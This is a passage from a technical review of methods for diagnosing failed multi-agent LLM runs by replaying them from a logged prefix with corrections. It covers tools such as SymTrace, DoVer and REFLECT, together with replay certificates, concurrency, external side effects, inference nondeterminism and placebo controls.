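where T is the task, s₀ the initial state, c the configuration, G the graph, O the order of events, and R the stored requests and results.

SymTrace replays a run by restarting the original multi-agent program with T, s₀ and c. This reruns the program's own code, including the parts that decide which agent speaks next and what each agent gets to read. SymTrace intercepts each model or tool call before it executes and compares it with the next record. The call's position and content must both match the record. For a model call, the content includes the messages, settings, tool descriptions and required reply format. For a tool call, it is the tool's name and inputs.

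If the call matches, SymTrace returns the recorded result without contacting the model or tool. It then hashes the resulting entry and compares it with the original. If the call doesn't match, SymTrace stops and reports the first difference. It never searches further down the log for a match, since that could give an agent a result recorded for a different call.

At the suspect step, SymTrace stops using the log. It adds guidance to the model's request and sends the request to the real model. Every model and tool call after that is live.

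In the camera run, the planner's request, the researcher's two decisions to open a page, and the pages would all come from the log. At step 4, the researcher's model would receive its original history plus a line such as "check the currency of each price", and would write a new report. Unlike in the bare procedure, the investigator would not dictate the corrected report, so the researcher could ignore the advice.

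SymTrace guarantees an accurate prefix only under four conditions:

- the task, initial state, program code and configuration are the same as in the original run;
- the program itself is deterministic, so that the same state and the same results always lead to the same next request;
- the log contains every model reply, tool result, outside input and scheduling decision that affected the run;
- the replay returns a recorded result only after checking the request against the log.

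Replay works even if models and websites respond unpredictably, because it takes their responses from the log. But it is guaranteed to restore only what the log records, not hidden state inside the program or changes in outside services.

### What the study of 536 failures found

The researchers ran 200 web tasks on each of three multi-agent frameworks (AG2, CrewAI and Magentic-One), which gave 536 usable failures from 600 runs. For each failed run, three annotators independently marked the earliest step with a fixable error connected to the failure, and a fourth made the final decision. The first three had all picked the same step in 74% of cases.

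The first experiment tested how reliably each failure recurred. The researchers reran every task three times from the start and replayed it three times from the marked step without correction. A language model judged whether each new run had failed in the same way as the original.

| How often the same failure recurred | Full rerun | SymTrace replay |
|---|---|---|
| In a single attempt | 67.97% | 80.78% |
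| In all three attempts | 41.42% | 52.43% |

SymTrace rebuilt the prefix correctly every time, with all 6,159 reused entries matching their originals. Results still varied because the agents generated everything from the marked step onwards afresh, and because the judge made errors. In one task, three replays with identical prefixes produced three different unsupported answers. In another, Wikipedia answered a request in the original run but rejected it in the replay for exceeding the rate limit. An audit of 72 of the judge's verdicts found five clear mistakes, all missed recurrences, so the true recurrence rates may be slightly higher.

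Replay's advantage over rerunning grew with the number of entries it could reuse from the original run. In 71% of the failures, the marked step came so early that SymTrace reused only two or three entries, and replay beat rerunning by 9.8 percentage points per attempt. The gain was 17.8 points with four to eight reused entries and 25.7 with nine or more. Replay therefore helps more with failures that begin late in a long run than the overall difference of about 13 points suggests.

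The second experiment compared ways to repair the 536 failures. Full reruns fixed at most 6.90%, even with three attempts each. Asking the agents to reflect on their previous answer fixed 4.29%, and adding a critic's advice fixed 3.73%. A single replay from a step that an automatic detector had flagged as suspicious, with guidance based on the symptoms the detector found, fixed 108 failures, or 20.15%.

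Restoring the prefix does not alone explain that result. When the researchers used the same replay system to give general advice at a randomly chosen step, they fixed 3.73%, and at the last step only 1.31%. The detector improved both the choice of step and the advice, so the results don't show how much each contributed. The researchers also did not replay the flagged steps without advice, which would have shown how many of the 108 runs would have recovered by chance.

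Another weakness of the experiments is how they handle outside state. Of the 200 tasks, 70 asked the agents to change something on a website. The researchers kept every failure in the study, whether or not its continuation depended on an earlier change, and they acknowledge that SymTrace's guarantee doesn't cover variation from unrestored outside state. All the experiments also used a single model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

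### Measuring how well a restoration works

An investigator needs a way to check whether a restored run would behave like the original if nobody changed anything. Pakhomov and Nijkamp call the result of this check a replay certificate. It is the measured rate at which restored runs agree with a reference run when both continue under the same fixed rules without correction.

Their snapshot experiment from the previous section shows why this needs measuring. A fixed script continued from 24 saved states of a benchmark whose tools fail at random. They restored five copies of each state. In all 24 cases, the copies had identical hashes of their saved data and behaved identically. But the live run had gone differently, so an investigator who compared only the copies would have wrongly concluded that the restoration was exact.

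| States in which the runs differed, out of 24 | Tools fail 5% of the time | Tools fail 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Five restored copies compared with each other | 0 | 0 |
| Restored copies compared with the live run | 9 | 20 |
| Same, after also restoring the random stream's position | 0 | 0 |
| Prefix re-executed from the start, compared with the live run | 0 | 0 |
| Final grade, in any comparison | 0 | 0 |

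The snapshots did not include the position in the random sequence, so each restored copy started the sequence over. The copies therefore agreed with each other but differed from the live run about as often as they would have with unrelated random numbers, for which Pakhomov and Nijkamp calculated rates of 45% and 84%. Re-executing the prefix from the start avoided the problem because it used up the same random numbers as the live run.

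The final grades never differed because the script retried a failed tool call until it worked. A check based only on success or failure would therefore have found nothing wrong. A language model might change its plan after a tool failure, but the experiment did not use a model, so we can't tell from it how often that would alter the result.

Their paper suggests the following way to measure a certificate:

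1. Decide in advance what agreement is necessary: identical continuations for the same-run question, or similar rates of success, within a chosen margin, for the how-often question.
2. Choose a range of points at which to restore runs, and count restorations that crash as well as those that work.
3. From each point, continue a restored copy with nothing changed, and compare it with a separate reference. The reference can be the live run or a run rebuilt from the start, but not another copy of the same snapshot.
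4. Compare the individual tool results and the final state, and not just the grade.
5. Plant some known differences to see whether the comparison finds them.
6. Report the rate of agreement with the number of points tested.

The fifth step cannot detect that state is missing if the snapshots never included it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp's hash comparison caught all 45 small changes they planted in their snapshots, such as removing the last message, but it could not detect the missing position in the random sequence, which the snapshots had never included.

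For agents that use a hosted model, it may only be possible to certify that success rates are similar. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same seed to one outside provider, they could compare only four pairs of replies, and none matched. On a server they controlled, all 34 replies matched. The sample is tiny, but the result agrees with what others have found about hosted models.

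According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, none of the earlier counterfactual execution methods they examined had reported a replay certificate. Shah's Causal Agent Replay comes close by computing an action-match rate, the share of replayed decisions that lead to the same action as the original, but the paper gives no figure for it. SymTrace's 6,159 matching entries are good evidence that it rebuilt the logged history, but they are not a full certificate because they don't show whether the files, databases and websites behind that history were also back in their original state.

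### Messages from agents that work at the same time

The usual definition of the decisive step assumes that exactly one agent acts at a time. Many systems let agents or tools run in parallel, so the order of events can affect the result. *Auditing Action Settlement in LLM Agent Environments* (2026) gives the example of several agents in a simulated world requesting the same space or limited object. Even if the agents' intentions stay the same, the order in which the system accepts their requests can change who gets access and how far each agent progresses.

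The log may not contain the order in which tool calls actually took effect. LangGraph, a widely used framework for building agents, lets a model issue several tool calls in one turn and runs them at the same time. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) examined 33 such turns in which the order of the calls mattered. In 24, the calls took effect in a different order from the one the model had asked for, but the message history listed the results in the requested order in all 33.

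Suppose an agent deletes an old file and writes a new version under the same name in one turn. If the deletion finishes last, the file is gone, but the log shows a deletion followed by a successful write. An investigator who re-executes the actions in the logged order will end up with a file that was missing at that point in the original run, and the failure may disappear even though nothing has been fixed.

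Running the calls one at a time removed all the reorderings in that study. This helps with future runs, but to replay an old one the investigator needs to know when each call took effect. SymTrace records the order in which it observed events but does not control the program's scheduler. If two agents work in parallel and their requests arrive in a different order during a replay, SymTrace stops with a mismatch. *Chronicle* does not capture parallel tool calls at all.

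### Live websites, payments and e-mails

Feeding back recorded pages keeps the prefix accurate even if the websites have changed, but those changes can still affect the continuation. Suppose shop B has raised its price to 520 dollars since the camera run. The corrected report leads the checker to shop B's page, where it finds the new price and changes the answer to 468 euros. The outcome check still requires 450 euros, so it records a failure even though the correction worked.

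One solution is to freeze the websites too, so that the continuation reads saved copies. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) warns that a fixed list of recorded responses is not enough, because the agents may now request something that nobody recorded. The investigator needs to decide in advance how to handle such requests. For example, the replay could fetch the live page and flag the run, or stop and count the run as unusable. If agents can alter the simulated environment, the investigator also has to reset it between attempts.

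Actions that change the outside world are harder to handle, because every method of restoration can get them wrong. An agent restored to a point before a payment may pay again. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ACRFence* with a single agent and a simulated bank. The money went out twice in all ten trials in which the software restored the agent to a point before a transfer, and in none of the ten trials without a restoration. The bank recognised duplicates by their reference number, but the restored agent made up a new number each time. They also collected reports of similar faults, including repeated e-mails and charges, from 12 agent frameworks.

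Feeding back the log has the opposite effect, because it can record that the agent created a calendar entry when no such entry exists in the restored world. If the agent tries to edit the entry after the corrected step, the edit will fail for a reason unrelated to the correction. *Repair or Resample?* therefore considers a replay safe only if the continuation does not depend on an earlier change of this kind, if the investigator can reset the service and safely make the change again, or if the service can return to its own saved state.

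*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any way of rolling back. It recommends recording irreversible actions and returning the recorded response when an agent repeats one, instead of carrying out the action again. For example, this prevents a second payment but doesn't undo the first.

Shah's customer-support agent wrongly issued a refund, and restoring the run cannot return the money. The investigator can still test whether the agent would have refused, but only by using a stand-in for the payment system in which the order has not yet been refunded. Shah's demonstrations use simulated tools, and he puts real tools with side effects outside the scope of his method. *Chronicle* also advises using a sandbox, an isolated test environment, whenever a destructive tool runs live during a replay.

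### Models that have changed or disappeared

A provider may update or withdraw the model that an agent used. This doesn't affect the prefix, because the log contains the old model's replies. But the continuation needs a live model, and replaying with the new model changes both the suspect step and the agent. If the corrected run succeeds, the new model may be the reason. To check, the investigator can replay the run with the new model but without the correction. If that also succeeds, the investigator can no longer study the old failure by replay.

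Providers often use one name for successive versions of a model, so the model can change while its name stays the same. *Repair or Resample?* records the model name requested but not the version the server ran, and it does not attribute reproducibility to the name or the temperature setting. *Replayable Financial Agents* recommends logging both the settings the developer requested and those that reached the provider, since the two can differ.

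Models with downloadable weights are safer in this respect because the investigator can keep a copy. *ReplayRCA* took about two thirds of its failed runs from agents based on such models, partly to keep their continuations reproducible. If an agent depends on a hosted model, the investigator may be able to replay a failure only while the provider keeps that version available.

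## Choosing the correction

After restoring the run to the end of step 3, the investigator has to choose a replacement for step 4. This choice can determine whether the investigator blames step 4 for the failure, because one replacement may make the camera run succeed almost every time while another almost never does.

### Six kinds of correction

| Correction | Example in the camera run | What a flip suggests |
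|---|---|---|
| Draw the step again from the same model | The researcher's model writes a new report | The original report was an unlucky draw |
| Substitute a known correct action | The report reads "A: 480 euros, B: 500 dollars, about 450 euros" | The other agents can finish the task from a correct report |
| Edit a message or plan | The planner's request at step 1 asks for both prices in euros | Clearer instructions would have been enough |
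| Replace a tool result | Shop B's page at step 3 lists 450 euros | The agents succeed when no price needs converting |
| Edit the history an agent sees | The checker's history at step 9 includes shop B's page | The checker would have caught the error if it had seen the page |
| Change the model | A different model writes the report | The other model handles this step better |

Another correction is to delete or neutralise the step, a practice covered in the survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026). Deleting the researcher's report would leave the planner with no prices, so it would probably ask for them again. The deletion would then amount to a redraw with an extra turn.

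In all of these tests, the agents generate the continuation afresh. Some researchers instead correct one step and keep the later ones as logged. In the camera run, the analyst's difference of 20 euros would then stay in the log and the answer would still be shop A. *When Failures Propagate* (2026), a study of systems that search for documents in several rounds before answering, warns against treating the two kinds of test as interchangeable. Keeping the later steps shows whether they would support a correct answer after one local change. In one of the study's experiments, this test and a language model reading the log each located only 25% to 48% of the failures that began in the second or third round.

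### Three corrections applied to step 4

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose again that the checker catches a wrong price 10% of the time when both prices carry a currency. Suppose also that the researcher's model misreads shop B's page 90% of the time, perhaps because every other price it has seen was in euros, and that a reminder to check the currency raises its rate of correct readings to 70%. When the model reads the page correctly, it reports the price in dollars and converts it.

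| What happens at step 4 | Researcher reports the right price | Run succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Original report repeated | 0% | 10% |
| Redraw from the same model | 10% | 19% |
| "Check the currency of each price" added to the researcher's history | 70% | 73% |
| Correct report substituted | 100% | 100% |

Redrawing the report would suggest that the researcher probably didn't cause the failure, even though a correct report would have made the run succeed every time. In 20 replays, redrawing would produce about four successes, compared with two for the original report, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

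Redrawing a step from the same model compares it with what that model usually does in the same situation. This can expose an unusually bad draw, but if the model nearly always makes the mistake, the new draw will probably contain it too. The advantage of redrawing is that nobody has to know the correct action, and no outside knowledge is added to the run.

The substituted report tests the opposite extreme, since the researcher has no chance to make a mistake. A flip shows that the rest of the system works when given the right price, but not whether the researcher could have supplied it. The reminder falls in between and tests a fix that a developer could make.

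### Corrections that contain the answer

A correction that leaks the answer, such as "Shop B is cheaper, tell the user so", would make the run succeed at almost any step before the last. Leakage is more likely when whoever writes the correction knows the right answer. AgenTracer, for example, replaces agents' actions with guidance from an oracle that has access to the correct solution (Zhang et al.).

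One safeguard is to limit the correction to what the agent could have known from the prefix. The price of 500 dollars is allowed because it is on the page from step 3. "About 450 euros" is more doubtful, since nothing in the first three steps gives an exchange rate. A strict tester would write "500 dollars" and leave the conversion to the analyst. The run then succeeds if the analyst converts the price. If it only compares the figures, as in the earlier example with the checker's random draws, it still names shop A and the run usually fails.

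Step 4 may be decisive under the generous correction but not under the strict one, because the generous correction includes part of the analyst's work as well as the accurate price. The strict correction tests whether copying the price accurately would have been enough.

It can also be unclear whether an edited instruction leaks the answer. *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) used GPT-4o to repair 50 failed multi-agent runs from the Who&When dataset. In its worked example, GPT-4o changes the instruction "search for Oscar-winning films" to "search for 2023 Oscar-winning films", and the agents continue from there. This edit restores a detail the agents had lost if the user's question named the year, but it is a leak if GPT-4o inferred the year from the answer.

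Restricting the form of the correction makes it less likely to leak the answer. *ReplayRCA*, for example, allows only a single tool call and gives the agent that call's real result. A tester can also check for leakage by inserting the same text at a step nobody suspects. If the run succeeds just as often, the text may contain the answer, and the result is weak evidence about the suspect step.

A correction can also work simply because it gives the model another try. *From Anomalies to Failures* (2026) compared specific hints with a generic instruction to retry on 35 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark in which models fix real software faults. Hints about the error and hints about the failure each led to one more solved task than the generic retry. The authors call results from samples of this size only directional, but these results are a reason to compare a detailed correction with a generic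 one.

### Editing what an agent sees

Changing an agent's history does not change the files, accounts or websites. Pakhomov and Nijkamp divide such changes into four classes. The camera examples here are additions.

| Class | What the investigator changes | Example in the camera run |
|---|---|---|
| Healed history | Repairs errors in place, or substitutes an ideal history | The analyst sees "B: 500 dollars" in the researcher's report |
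| Provenance swap | Keeps the text identical but attributes it to another source | The analyst sees "B: 500 euros" as a tool result instead of a colleague's report |
| Placebo or length-matched history | Inserts harmless or idealised text with the same number of tokens and turns | Neutral text of equal length replaces the report |
| Counterfactual injection | Inserts an error, an outdated value or a summary where there was none | In a successful run, the analyst sees "500 euros" in place of "500 dollars" |

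Healing the history tests whether the error mattered. The length-matched version tests whether the agent struggled because of the history's length rather than its content. In one study that Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe, models repeatedly played a game that rewards cooperation but tempts each player to defect. Replacing rounds of an 80-round history with invented records of cooperation raised one model's cooperation rate from 6.9% to 97.4%. The invented records were as long as the real ones, so length alone could not explain the original lack of cooperation.

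A provenance swap tests whether the apparent author of a statement matters. Another cited study moved wrong claims in mathematics and logic, word for word, between the model's own reasoning and messages labelled as coming from a user, a tool or memory. Changing the label raised the rate at which models openly corrected the claim by 23 to 93 percentage points. Correcting the researcher with an inserted user message may therefore give a different result from putting the same words in the researcher's own report.

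*Beyond Skill Evolution* classifies problems with the information in an agent's history by whether that information is missing, degraded, buried or polluted. Each problem needs a different edit. For example, an investigator would add missing information but move buried information to where the model is more likely to use it.

### A corrected history in an uncorrected world

In the original camera run, the agents only read web pages, so an investigator can correct the researcher's report without changing anything else. Suppose instead that the planner ordered the camera from shop A at step 8. If the investigator restores the run to the end of step 8 and rewrites the history to say that shop B is cheaper, shop A's records still contain the order. The agents then have an order that nothing in their history explains. They may cancel it, ignore it or buy a second camera, and none of those reactions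 shows what would have happened if the researcher had read the price correctly.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp call this combination "off-support", meaning that the agents could not have reached it by acting normally. To measure the error's total effect, the investigator has to either restore the run to a point before the error or correct the history and the outside world together. Changing only the history measures only how the agent's view of events affects its behaviour, given the world as it now is.

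Damage to the outside world can cause many of an agent's later failures. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite the ChainSWE benchmark, in which coding agents fix a series of bugs in the same code. Agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when the testers reset the code to a correct state before each one, but 36.5% when they inherited their own earlier changes. The inherited state accounted for 48% of the later failures. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) describes a method that lets agents return to earlier checkpoints. In one of its case studies, restoring a checkpoint brought back a condition that the next action needed, while text feedback alone did not.

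Teams of agents can have a similar mismatch between their histories. If the investigator changes the researcher's report only in the planner's history, the researcher's history still contains "500 euros". If the checker then asks the researcher to confirm the price, the researcher will probably repeat the old figure, leaving the planner with two contradictory reports. The run may then fail because of how the investigator made the correction.

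To avoid this, the investigator should change the message in the history of every agent that wrote or received it, and in any shared notes. The investigator should also check the researcher's written reasoning, which may explain why the price is in euros. The one good reason to change only the receiver's copy is to test whether a message became garbled on the way or went to the wrong agent.

### DoVer: testing a hypothesis by editing instructions

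Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built DoVer, an automatic debugger for teams of agents that mostly edits messages and plans. They first reviewed the labels for 29 failures in Who&When and found 14 uncertain. Nine of those 14 runs contained several attempts at the task, each with its own possible decisive error. Five involved poor coordination that they could not fairly blame on one agent, and in seven they saw no clear error at the labelled step. Some runs had more than one of these problems.

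DoVer therefore splits a failed run into attempts, which Ma and colleagues call trials. Each begins when the coordinating agent makes or revises a plan, and a language model finds the points where this happens. For each attempt, the model names a suspect agent and step and gives a reason. DoVer then turns this hypothesis into one of two edits:

- a clearer instruction from the coordinator to another agent, for example with missing context or corrected inputs;
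- a revised plan, with steps replaced, reordered or broken into smaller ones.

DoVer loads a checkpoint from just before the suspect step, makes the edit and lets the agents continue. It does this three times for each edit. A second language model checks whether the agents followed the edit and measures progress against up to five milestones taken from a human solution.

These checks lead to one of four verdicts. A hypothesis is "validated" if at least two of the three runs succeed. If fewer succeed, but at least two runs followed the edit and advanced by more than 20% of the milestones, it is "partially validated". If at least two runs followed the edit but made less progress, it is "refuted". All other hypotheses are "inconclusive", mostly because the agents did not carry out the edit.

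Ma and colleagues used GPT-4o for the agents and the debugger, and GPT-5 to judge progress and compliance. They had to produce new failures because the published logs did not contain enough state to replay the runs. The first three columns below cover Magentic-One, a team of agents whose coordinator directs a web browser agent and others. Its tasks come from AssistantBench and GAIA, two benchmarks that require looking up information. The fourth column covers a team built with AG2 that solves mathematics problems from GSMPlus.

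| | Who&When tasks from AssistantBench | Who&When tasks from GAIA | Other GAIA tasks, easiest level | GSMPlus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed runs | 26 | 26 | 26 | 214 |
| Attempts corrected | 72 | 99 | 63 | 198 |
| Replays that succeeded | 17.6% | 17.6% | 27.5% | 49.0% |
| Average gain in milestones | 0% | 8.8% | 15.7% | n/a |
| Hypotheses validated | 15.3% | 16.2% | 34.9% | n/a |
| Partially validated | 4.2% | 5.1% | 12.7% | n/a |
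| Refuted | 13.9% | 21.2% | 23.8% | n/a |
| Inconclusive | 66.7% | 57.6% | 28.6% | n/a |

The GSMPlus success rate covers only the 141 failures for which DoVer produced an edit. The debugger sometimes wrongly concluded that a run contained no mistake.

For comparison, Ma and colleagues tried two self-correction methods on the 26 GAIA failures from Who&When. In one, the model criticised and rewrote its final answer. In the other, the agents received the criticism and ran for one more round. The two methods repaired none of the failures. But both were applied at the end of the run, so they do not show how often the agents would have recovered if rerun from DoVer's checkpoints without an edit.

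The refuted cases show how much a replay's result depends on the quality of the edit. In one, the agents had to find when a train was due to arrive. The debugger concluded that the browser agent had failed to find a data file, but the agent had already opened it. The edit told the agent to open the file again, it did, and the run still failed. Ma and colleagues correctly count the hypothesis as refuted, but the result doesn't rule out a different mistake at the same step, because the edit only had the agent repeat something it had already done.

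In one inconclusive case, the edit told the browser agent to jump to the bottom of an article, but the agent had no tool for that and scrolled down only one page. Adding a scroll-to-bottom tool and better PDF handling let DoVer repair three GAIA tasks that had been inconclusive. DoVer does not make such changes itself because it edits only the coordinator's messages.

Other tools separate the correction's immediate effect from the run's final outcome differently. *EDGE* (2026), which looks for several errors in multi-agent runs, asks a language model whether the replacement text removes the named error, and tells it not to count later failures against a clear fix. *CUADebug* (2026), for agents that operate a computer, separately counts replays in which the original error disappears but a new critical error appears. In the camera run, this would distinguish a replay in which the researcher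 still reports euros from one in which the analyst receives dollars but then miscalculates.

### REFLECT and Introspecter

DoVer uses the replay result to judge the hypothesis it tested. *REFLECT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also uses it to revise the diagnosis. It examines the log of a run that ended without any visible fault, picks a candidate error step, and replays the run with a patch written for that diagnosis. If the patched run succeeds, REFLECT compares it with the failed run and uses the difference to make its final choice of error step.

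Pakhomov and Nijkamp give more detail on the replay. REFLECT inserts a repair message into the recorded conversation and runs the agent at temperature 0. Its two controls are a placebo and a repair at the wrong step. The wrong-step control helps guard against answer leakage, since a message that works at any step is weak evidence that the suspected step caused the failure. But both controls run at temperature 0.2, so they differ from the real repair in randomness as well as content. Lin and colleagues also do not explain how they restore the earlier state.

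On four benchmarks that require several steps of reasoning, REFLECT located errors more accurately than every other method using the same diagnosing model. Its largest gain was on logs of structured tool use. The paper reports that REFLECT still gives useful error locations when the correct answer is unknown. Replay then provides weaker evidence, because a changed answer is not necessarily a correct one.

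*Introspecter* applies the same idea to debates, in which several language models argue over a question before settling on an answer. Debates can fail when an error spreads or when participants conform to the majority or agree too early. An investigator marks suspected failure points in the transcript, changes an agent's state at one of them, and simulates the rest of the debate. People can also take part. Introspecter supports both cooperative discussion and debates in which each participant argues an assigned position with citations.

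Being able to edit an agent's state is especially useful in a debate, because a debater may keep defending its original claim if the investigator changes only the message the other participants receive. When debaters are assigned positions, a correction that makes one abandon its side also breaks the rules of the debate. The investigator can avoid this by correcting the evidence the debater cites and leaving its position unchanged.

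### Several candidates, and who finishes the run

A single badly chosen correction can make a step that caused the failure look harmless, so some tools try more than one. *CausalFlow* (2026) gives a language model the step, its context and feedback on the failure, and asks for several corrections that change as little as possible. The step counts as responsible if at least one correction makes the run succeed.

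This rule makes it easier to blame a step by accident. If the agents recover on their own 10% of the time, replaying five useless corrections once each will produce at least one success 41% of the time. A single success is therefore weaker evidence against the step when the investigator has tried more corrections.

The best correction also depends on the model that finishes the run. Liao and Liang (2026), in *Repairs for Whom?*, replayed failed runs by single agents based on small language models. They scored each correction by its net gain, the probability of success with the corrected action minus the probability with the original one. In one household task, sending the agent to the fridge was the best correction for Qwen2.5-7B at the first step, but the larger Qwen2.5-14B gained most from the same correction 20 steps later. Qwen3.8-flash, a stronger model, succeeded wherever it took over,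 with or without a correction, so every correction had a net gain of zero for it.

Across 60 failures of the 7B agent in ALFWorld, a household environment, choosing corrections by their effect on the 14B model instead of on the agent itself lowered the success probability by 0.25. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, it lowered the average reward by 0.07. Running more replays with the larger model barely helped, since 20 per correction were no more useful than two with the agent's own model.

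Temperature 0 is also a poor substitute for the agent's normal settings. In ALFWorld, choosing corrections at temperature 0 lowered the success probability by 0.08 to 0.13, partly because the model repeats its mistakes at that temperature. REFLECT's replays may have the same problem, though Liao and Liang did not test REFLECT.

DoVer accepts a correction that succeeds in two of three replays. This rule and two other published rules were tested on runs chosen because some correction was known to help. The three rules lost between 0.23 and 0.58 compared with choosing the correction that had the highest net gain, because they do not rank the corrections they accept. The tests covered only the acceptance rules, and DoVer uses its rule to judge a hypothesis, so a poor choice of repair doesn't necessarily mean a wrong diagnosis.

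### What to record before the first replay

An investigator who rewrites a correction until the run succeeds can make almost any step look guilty. Writing down the choices beforehand makes that harder, and lets someone else judge the result. For a strict test of step 4, the record might look like this:

| Choice | Entry for the camera run |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | The researcher copied a dollar price as euros at step 4 |
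| Kind of correction and exact text | Substituted message: "A: 480 euros, B: 500 dollars" |
| Who wrote the correction | A developer who had read the log and knew the right answer |
| Where each fact comes from | 480 euros from step 2, 500 dollars from step 3 |
| Every place the change appears | The researcher's and planner's histories and the shared log |
| Changes to the outside world | None, since the agents had only read web pages |
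| Steps kept and steps generated afresh | Steps 1 to 3 kept, everything after step 4 fresh |
| Who continues the run | The same four agents, with their original models, instructions and temperatures |
| Sign that the correction took effect | The planner passes "500 dollars" to the analyst |
| Number of corrections and rule for combining results | One correction; any later version gets its own entry and its own result |

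## Separating the effect of the correction from chance

A single successful replay of the camera run does not show that the correction worked, because the checker sometimes opens shop B's page on its own. The investigator also needs to know how often the run succeeds when replayed without the correction.

### Why continuations from the same prefix differ

Most of the variation comes from sampling, because the software draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities. The temperature setting controls how often it draws unlikely tokens, and at temperature 0 it always takes the most likely one. One different word early in a message can lead to a different tool call, and the two continuations may then have little in common.

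Continuations often differ even at temperature 0, which should make them identical. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, configured five models to be deterministic and ran each one ten times on each of eight tasks. Accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs, and no model gave repeatable accuracy on every task.

The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Starting from 10²⁰, adding 0.1 and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the computer rounds the first sum back to 10²⁰. Subtracting first gives 0.1.

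*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, attributes the varying answers to changes in batch size. Servers process requests from many users together, and their software splits up the additions differently depending on how many requests there are. A user's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is. The article rejects a common explanation, that the answers vary because the parallel cores of a graphics chip finish in an unpredictable order. A language model's computation does not depend on which core finishes first, and a server that receives exactly the same requests produces exactly the same output.

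The company sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City". The company then rewrote the arithmetic routines so that the order of additions no longer depended on the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the rewritten routines took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26.

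Deterministic serving was available in 2026, but it was not the norm. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how developers added the company's approach to SGLang, a widely used open-source program for serving models, as an option that users have to switch on. Deterministic serving can also be much slower. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a drop of up to 74% in the number of tokens a server could produce.

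Their own system processes each prompt alone and then pads every later batch to the same size, which lets it keep most of the fast routines. It was 15 to 324% faster than the rewritten routines and gave identical outputs in their tests. The guarantee holds only when the hardware, software and number format stay the same.

An investigator who sends requests one at a time can still get different answers to the same request. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) reports that output can change when the server reuses stored computations for the beginning of a prompt. This matters for replay because every continuation starts from the same long prefix, and the server may have the computations for that prefix stored on one attempt but not on the next.

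Rounding differences change the chosen token at temperature 0 only when the two most likely tokens are nearly tied. Above temperature 0, they also affect which token the software draws. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that the differences have a negligible effect on tokens with probabilities near 0 or 1 and a significant effect on tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8.

### What seeds, local models and shared random numbers can fix

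A seed is the starting number for the software's random number generator, and the same seed gives the same sequence of draws. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that a seed controls the sampling but not the rounding.

| Measure | What it fixes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0 | The random choice of tokens | Rounding differences, and an agent that may behave differently from the one that failed |
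| Fixed seed | The sequence of random draws | Rounding differences that change the probabilities |
| Local model, one request at a time | Variation from other users' requests | Possible differences between stored and recomputed prefixes |
| Deterministic serving | Rounding differences on one hardware and software set-up | Differences after either changes |
| Same random numbers with and without the correction | Some of the luck that separates the two sets of replays | Everything after the two texts diverge |

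None of these measures stops a live website from changing, and some may not be available with hosted models. GPT-5 doesn't let users set the temperature, according to *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025). Pakhomov and Nijkamp failed to reproduce a hosted model's replies with a fixed seed. The replies included no identifier for the system that had produced them, so the researchers could not rule out that the provider had ignored the seed.

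Repeated replays are needed even when the system is perfectly reproducible. With a fixed seed, the checker in the camera run either always opens shop B's page or never does, so 20 replays with that seed provide no more information than one. To estimate how often the run succeeds, an investigator needs to use a different seed for each replay. Reproducibility still helps, because someone else can rerun any replay with its seed and get the same result.

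It also lets the investigator use the same seeds with and without the correction, a technique called common random numbers. For example, the investigator could run replays in pairs, one with the original report and one with the replacement report "A: 480 euros, B: 500", which raises the checker's chance of catching the error from 10% to 40%.

Suppose the corrected run succeeds 40% of the time and the original 10%. With separate random numbers, the variance of the difference within a pair is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.33. If the checker draws the same random number in both replays, the corrected run succeeds whenever the original does. The difference then equals 1 in 30% of pairs and 0 in the rest, so the variance falls to 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The investigator needs about a third fewer replays for the same precision.

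In real agents, though, the pairing stops working once the two texts diverge, so the technique is more practical for random events outside the model, such as tool failures.

### Why one flip proves little

In *ReplayRCA*, the benchmark that scores diagnoses of single-agent failures by replay, agents succeeded in 27.7% of continuations when the testers picked a random step and repeated it unchanged. If 28% of replays succeed without any useful correction, three replays of a useless correction will produce at least one success 63% of the time (1 − 0.72³).

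One flip raises the odds that a step was responsible, but not by much. Suppose the investigator starts by thinking there is a 10% chance that step 4 caused the failure. Suppose also that correcting the responsible step makes the run succeed 80% of the time, and correcting any other step 28% of the time. After one flip in one replay, the chance that step 4 was responsible is 24%. After five flips in five replays, it is 95%.

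Testing more steps raises the risk of blaming a harmless one. If an investigator corrects 20 harmless steps once each and the run recovers by chance 20% of the time, four recoveries are expected, and the chance of seeing none is about 1%. The rule that blames the earliest step whose correction succeeds would then name a specific step that didn't cause the failure, and about two times out of three it would be one of the first five.

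One failed replay is also weak evidence against a correction. If the right correction raises the success rate to 50%, a single replay will still fail half the time, and three replays will all fail one time in eight.

### Placebo replays

The investigator measures spontaneous recovery with placebo replays, which restore the run in the same way as the real test but repeat the original step word for word. In the camera run, the researcher again reports "B: 500 euros" and the agents continue from there. The estimated effect of the correction is the success rate with the correction minus the success rate with the placebo.

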